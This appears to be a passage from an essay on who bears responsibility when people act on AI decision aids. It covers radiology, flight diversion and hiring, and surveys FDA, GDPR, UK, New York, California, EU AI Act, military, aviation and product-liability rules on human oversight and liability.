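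AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less severely when they were told the AI's error rates. This is sensible. Suppose the software flags 100 of every 1,000 scans and only ten of the 100 contain a bleed. A radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right, but the jurors see only a case in which the software was right, and they don't know about the 90 false flags unless someone tells them.

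These judgments give radiologists a reason to agree with the software even when they think it is wrong. If a radiologist dismisses a correct flag, the patient may sue, and the software's output will be evidence. But a patient who gets an unnecessary scan because the radiologist accepted a false flag will probably never know it was unnecessary. Over many patients, this could lead to more needless tests and fewer independent opinions.

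How the radiologist worked also affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people judged a similar case. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for one who read it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the study did not explore the reasons. Jurors may reasonably take a second reading as a sign of care. But a hospital could also add a hurried second reading mainly to influence a jury, and that reading would take time and might catch very few errors.

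### What a fair assignment of responsibility requires

The versions below change the facts of the diversion one at a time to show what must be true before it is fair to put most of the blame on the captain. In each, the captain still chooses A and the accident still happens.

If the notice never reached the aircraft, the captain lacked the knowledge needed to reject A. The test has to be what the captain could reasonably have found out, because otherwise anyone could escape blame by not reading the papers. It also has to cover what the captain could have found out about the software, because a captain who believes that the database includes tonight's notices has less reason to look for them elsewhere.

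Or suppose the notice was on page 40 and the captain had only twenty seconds. The captain would not have had time to use the information, so including it would have made no difference. The doctor with 60 cases an hour is in the same position, however conscientious, so the person who set that pace is responsible for many of the errors the doctor misses.

The captain may know that option A is unsafe but need permission to go anywhere else from a dispatcher who doesn't answer. Douer and Meyer cite earlier work that calls this a responsibility–authority double bind, in which someone has a duty without the power to carry it out. The captain would need the authority to reject the whole list as well as to choose from it.

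The authority to choose is useless without a real alternative. If the software permits only A and two airports with even shorter runways, the captain has no good option. An advisory list avoids this problem only if the person can find and assess other options. A search box that gave no runway lengths would help the captain very little.

Finally, suppose the airline has disciplined captains who overruled the software and used more fuel. The captain is formally free to choose B but has learned that disagreeing is risky. Fear of a reprimand reduces the captain's blame in a doubtful case, such as choosing A over B when the reports conflict, and the airline shares that blame. The fear doesn't excuse landing on a runway the captain knows is too short.

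These conditions can be met to different degrees, and when one isn't fully met, the person who chose may still be responsible. In Manzey and colleagues' simulation, so many people with an aid ordered the wrong repair that the setup probably contributed to the mistake. But more than half of the people with the same aids caught the error, so the setup didn't make the mistake unavoidable.

When a condition is missing, responsibility should shift towards whoever could have supplied it. That may be the supplier who omitted the notices, the manager who set the pace, or the designer who cut the list. This addresses much of the worry about responsibility gaps without implying that the captain controlled everything. Naming the operator as the responsible person, as a Pentagon official did when discussing Maven, therefore assigns the role but doesn't establish whether the operator had the means to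 fill it.

In an emergency, there may not be enough time to check the options, and that may be no one's fault. It is then fair to judge a captain by what a competent captain could have done in the minutes available. A clinic that runs at 60 cases an hour every day does not have that excuse. A doctor there who can see that most approvals are unchecked and tells no one does not have it either, unless speaking up would also bring a penalty.

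## How law assigns responsibility for aided decisions

Courts and regulators look at facts such as whether the screen showed one option or several, whether the reviewer had the authority to disagree, and who supplied the software. These are easier to establish than a person's share of a decision in bits, which no law measures. The same shortlist can pass one of these tests and fail another. Many of the rules changed in 2025 and 2026, and some of the most detailed ones don't apply yet.

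### Whether the form of the output matters

In the United States, the form of a program's output helps determine whether the program is a medical device. The maker of a device must follow federal safety rules and often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In 2016 Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. The FDA interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance it issued on 29 January. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

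1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

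The rash program fails the first criterion because it analyses photographs. The FDA's examples of devices include almost identical software, which gives a prioritised list of diagnoses based on how an abnormality looks in an image. A program that ranked diagnoses from the symptoms and test results in a patient's record could qualify for the exclusion.

A list of options, ranked or not, meets the third criterion if the software isn't meant to replace or direct the professional's judgment, but a specific output or directive doesn't. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that a single output may be more likely than a list to cause automation bias, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*.

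Industry lawyers objected that this encouraged artificial choices. The law firm Covington writes that the 2022 version seemed to require a list even when only one option was appropriate. Sidley's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2022) warned that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good. Suppose a program gives shingles a probability of 97% and every other diagnosis 1% or less. To avoid regulation, its developer might add two diagnoses at 1% each. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take a doctor an extra minute, for a 2% chance that one of them is right. If the doctor ignores them, the decision is the same as before, but the software has a different legal status. The experiments on command decisions also give the old rule little support, since a ranked list offered no obvious protection against wrong advice.

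The FDA has since relaxed its position and does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. For example, a program may offer several diagnoses for one patient but only one for another patient if the alternatives are highly improbable.

Law firms describe this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* presents it as letting software with a single recommendation count as a non-device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. Their reading fits the text better, and it means the agency could reverse this choice without a change in the statute. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) adds that the guidance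 doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may escape enforcement, but the same program remains a regulated device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

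The guidance discusses automation bias under this criterion and states that urgency increases it. Cooley complains that the FDA cites only one paper, from 2004, to support this concern. Later experiments with doctors support the general concern much better, but the evidence that urgency increases the bias is weaker.

A list can also fail the fourth criterion if the software leaves out supporting information. In one of the FDA's examples, a ranked list of cancer drugs qualifies because the doctor can see how the software set the order, read the full studies and identify those that best match the patient. A ranked list of depression treatments doesn't qualify because the software doesn't provide the full studies or show which ones best match the patient.

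But the criteria concern the maker's intended use. If the maker expects doctors to have plenty of time and a clinic gives them nine seconds per option, the clinic's schedule doesn't make the software a device. The exclusion also doesn't protect a doctor from a malpractice claim.

The FDA is considering how to regulate generative AI in medical devices. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a discussion paper the agency published in August would treat a function that gives only a risk score differently from one that gives a strongly worded recommendation to act. The FDA's paper is not guidance and does not change any duties.

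### Whether a person really decided

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company might try to avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm", or by supplying a score and leaving the decision to someone else.

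The EU's Court of Justice addressed the second possibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

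The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU also saw a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't have the information. Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

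The judgment does not specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A bank that refuses 99% of applicants with low scores clearly does, but a bank that reads those applicants' files and refuses 60% of them may not.

The ruling could affect recruitment. Suppose a vendor's software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads the first ten files. The recruiter chooses among those ten, but nobody considers the other 390. Under the court's reasoning, the ranking itself might be the decision that rejects them. However, the case concerned a credit score, and a court might treat a shortlist differently, for instance if the recruiter often read further down the list.

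Whether the law treats an employee who clicks "confirm" as having made the decision depends on what counts as human involvement. European data protection authorities state in their guidelines that oversight must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that employees reviewed these cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

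A person affected by an automated decision also has a right to meaningful information about its logic. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) discusses a case in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in her position must get an understandable explanation of how the company used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. In the diversion software, the equivalent would be telling the captain that B would have come first with a slightly better weather rating.

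The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change, and EDRi welcomed it in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the Council has agreed its negotiating position and that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own. For now, the existing article and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

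The UK has already rewritten its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, generally permit significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

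New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. Employers who use it must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's rules mention rankings as a type of output, but they define substantial assistance narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

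The law applies if an employer gives the ranking a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and references 25%, but not if the ranking and the interview swap weights, even if the ranking determined who got an interview. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their use of the software.

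California's privacy regulator instead specifies what the person must do. Its rules on automated decisions apply when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, they must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

A recruiter who looks only at the ranking fails the second condition, however much authority they have. California's test comes closest of these tests to the conditions for fairly blaming a captain. It doesn't account for time, though, so an employer could write a job description that satisfies the test and still set an impossible pace. Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these rules.

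### What the overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on both the makers of "high-risk" AI systems and the organisations that use them. Such systems include many of those used in hiring, credit and medical devices.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, particularly when a system gives recommendations for decisions that people will make.

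Requiring that users remain aware of a bias is a modest goal. In the recruiting experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning led people to check more but did not measurably improve their choices. A maker could nominally comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. Regulators would learn more from test results showing how often users reject wrong recommendations.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though lawmakers can waive this for police and border control. Two reviewers who see the same ranked list of faces may still make the same mistake.

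Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to follow the maker's instructions, and to monitor the system. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article sets no minimum. A clinic that gives a well-trained doctor 60 cases an hour might therefore argue that it has complied, though a regulator might disagree.

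As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 are not yet binding. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. It adopted the AI part of its reform package on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

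Even then, the Act's requirements will not cover some of the decision aids discussed earlier. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law, although the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules.

### Commanders and captains

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon last reissued in 2023, calls for appropriate human judgment. It also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive further requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand.

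The directive covers weapon systems, so it is unclear how far it applies to software such as Maven, which helps choose targets but doesn't fire. The law of war still applies to the person who orders the attack. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also requires commanders to take feasible precautions. The word "feasible" allows a commander some leeway when time is short, but much less to a headquarters that could have assigned more reviewers and chose not to.

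A pilot in command has wider legal authority than almost any other user of a decision aid. US aviation rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary. Software that lists only three airports can make a fourth harder to choose, but the pilot still has the legal authority to go there.

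The same rules require the pilot in command to become familiar with all available information about a flight before it begins, including the runway lengths at airports they intend to use. A captain who overlooked a notice in the briefing papers would find it hard to argue that the software should have displayed it.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that classifies aviation AI systems by how they divide work and authority with people. Software that helps a pilot choose among options belongs to the first level, where the pilot keeps full authority. EASA asks developers to consider what users need to understand and how the system explains its output. The guidance does not replace the captain's legal duties. In late 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications based on this work.

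### Who pays

A company that sells ranking software may argue that it only advises and that its customers decide. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a California federal court, tests this argument. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Workday denies discriminating and says employers control their own hiring.

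In July 2024, the judge allowed part of the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had delegated a traditional hiring task to Workday's software, which recommended some applicants and rejected others. The judge contrasted the software with a spreadsheet, whose maker takes no part in choosing applicants. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

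In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age discrimination claim against Workday as a group. The order did not establish that the software discriminated or that Workday must pay anyone. If the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent succeeds, a vendor could be liable for a shortlist even though a recruiter made the final choice. The employer could be liable too, since having an agent doesn't release it from its own duties. The individual recruiter usually can't be sued under the federal laws in question.

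The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against the maker for injuries. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The maker's liability to that person isn't reduced if somebody else also contributed to the harm. If a defective program and a careless doctor together cause a missed lymphoma, the maker can't reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the doctor. The maker and the doctor's employer may then argue over who pays what share.

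However, a wrong diagnosis doesn't prove that a program was defective. A program that carries an accurate warning that it misses one lymphoma in ten might miss one without being defective. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury and damage to property, so an applicant who loses a job opportunity would have to claim under another law.

The Montreal Convention covers most international flights. If it covered the flight in the accident at airport A, the passengers could claim from the airline. Up to a fixed limit per passenger, the airline must pay for injuries even if nobody on its staff was at fault. Above the limit, it can avoid paying by proving that it wasn't negligent or that somebody else alone caused the accident. The passengers therefore don't have to establish what part the captain, the engineer and the database supplier each played before they get any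 money. The airline can make its own claim against the supplier afterwards.

### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Many of these rules depend on people noticing when software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that promising human oversight even so can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, leading a government to adopt software it should have rejected and then blame the employee who failed to correct it.

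Green also criticises rules that apply only when no person is involved, because they give an agency a reason to add a reviewer who contributes very little. Tests of "meaningful" involvement are meant to prevent this, but he doubts that meaningful review is possible in many cases, even when reviewers are given training and explanations.

He proposes placing the burden on institutions. Before a government agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify doing so and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. A benefits office, for example, could test caseworkers on past claims, some with wrong recommendations, and publish how many of the errors they caught.

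This is a better basis for approval than a job title, but it has drawbacks. A small agency may lack the staff to run a good test, and caseworkers may check more carefully during a test than they do a year later. Another drawback is that Green's argument concerns governments, and a private employer has no comparable public to approve its hiring software, although a regulator could demand the same evidence.

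A human decision maker can be worth keeping even if they catch few errors. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* that treating people justly can require judging each case on its own merits, whereas an algorithm generalises from other cases. For example, a recruiter can take into account that an applicant stopped working to care for a dying parent, even if the software has no field for it. The recruiter can do this only for applicants whose files they read.

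In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish several purposes a person may serve in a decision process, including correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, treating those affected with dignity, slowing the process down and accepting responsibility for it. They criticise lawmakers for requiring a human without specifying the purpose. Someone checking for errors needs time and independent information, while someone hearing complaints needs patience and the power to reverse a decision.

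The purpose of human review affects where in the process to place the reviewer. Suppose software rejects 1,000 applicants and the employer has ten hours for review. Reviewing every rejection would allow 36 seconds each. If 30 applicants appeal, a reviewer could instead spend 20 minutes on each appeal and hear from the applicant. The other 970 would get no review, and people who don't know why they were rejected may not appeal. Even so, 30 careful reviews are probably more useful than 1,000 cursory ones, as long as someone also monitors the overall results for discrimination.

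The table summarises the main duties and liabilities as they stand in December 2026, including those with a later starting date.

| Rule | Provider of the software | Deploying organisation | Individual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exclusion for clinical software | Must meet device rules unless the software meets all four criteria or the FDA chooses not to enforce them | No duties from the criteria themselves | No duties from the criteria; ordinary malpractice law applies |
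| GDPR, Article 22 | Has duties of its own if others draw strongly on its score | May leave significant decisions to software only under an exception, with safeguards | No separate duty; needs real authority for the review to count |
| UK Act of 2025 | Has duties if it makes the significant decision itself | Must inform people and allow human intervention and challenge | No separate duty; involvement must be meaningful to count |
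| New York City Local Law 144 | No direct duty to commission an audit | Must have an annual bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates | No separate duty |
| California privacy rules, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Has duties if it makes the significant decision itself | Must give notice, information and, with exceptions, a way to opt out | Must understand the output, analyse other relevant information and have authority for the review to count |
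| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Must design high-risk systems for effective oversight | Must assign competent, trained and supported overseers and monitor the system | Carries out the oversight that the organisation assigns |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Military developers must design and test weapons to allow appropriate human judgment | Commands must provide training and procedures | Commanders and operators must use appropriate care and follow the law of war |
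| Aviation rules | Must meet certification rules where they apply | The airline must train crews and operate safely | The captain has final authority and direct responsibility |
| US employment discrimination law | May be liable as the employer's agent; *Mobley* tests this | Liable for its own unlawful discrimination | Usually not personally liable under the federal laws in *Mobley* |
| EU Product Liability Directive, for products sold from 9 December 2026 | Liable for injury from a defect without proof of carelessness | Other national liability rules apply | Other national liability rules apply |
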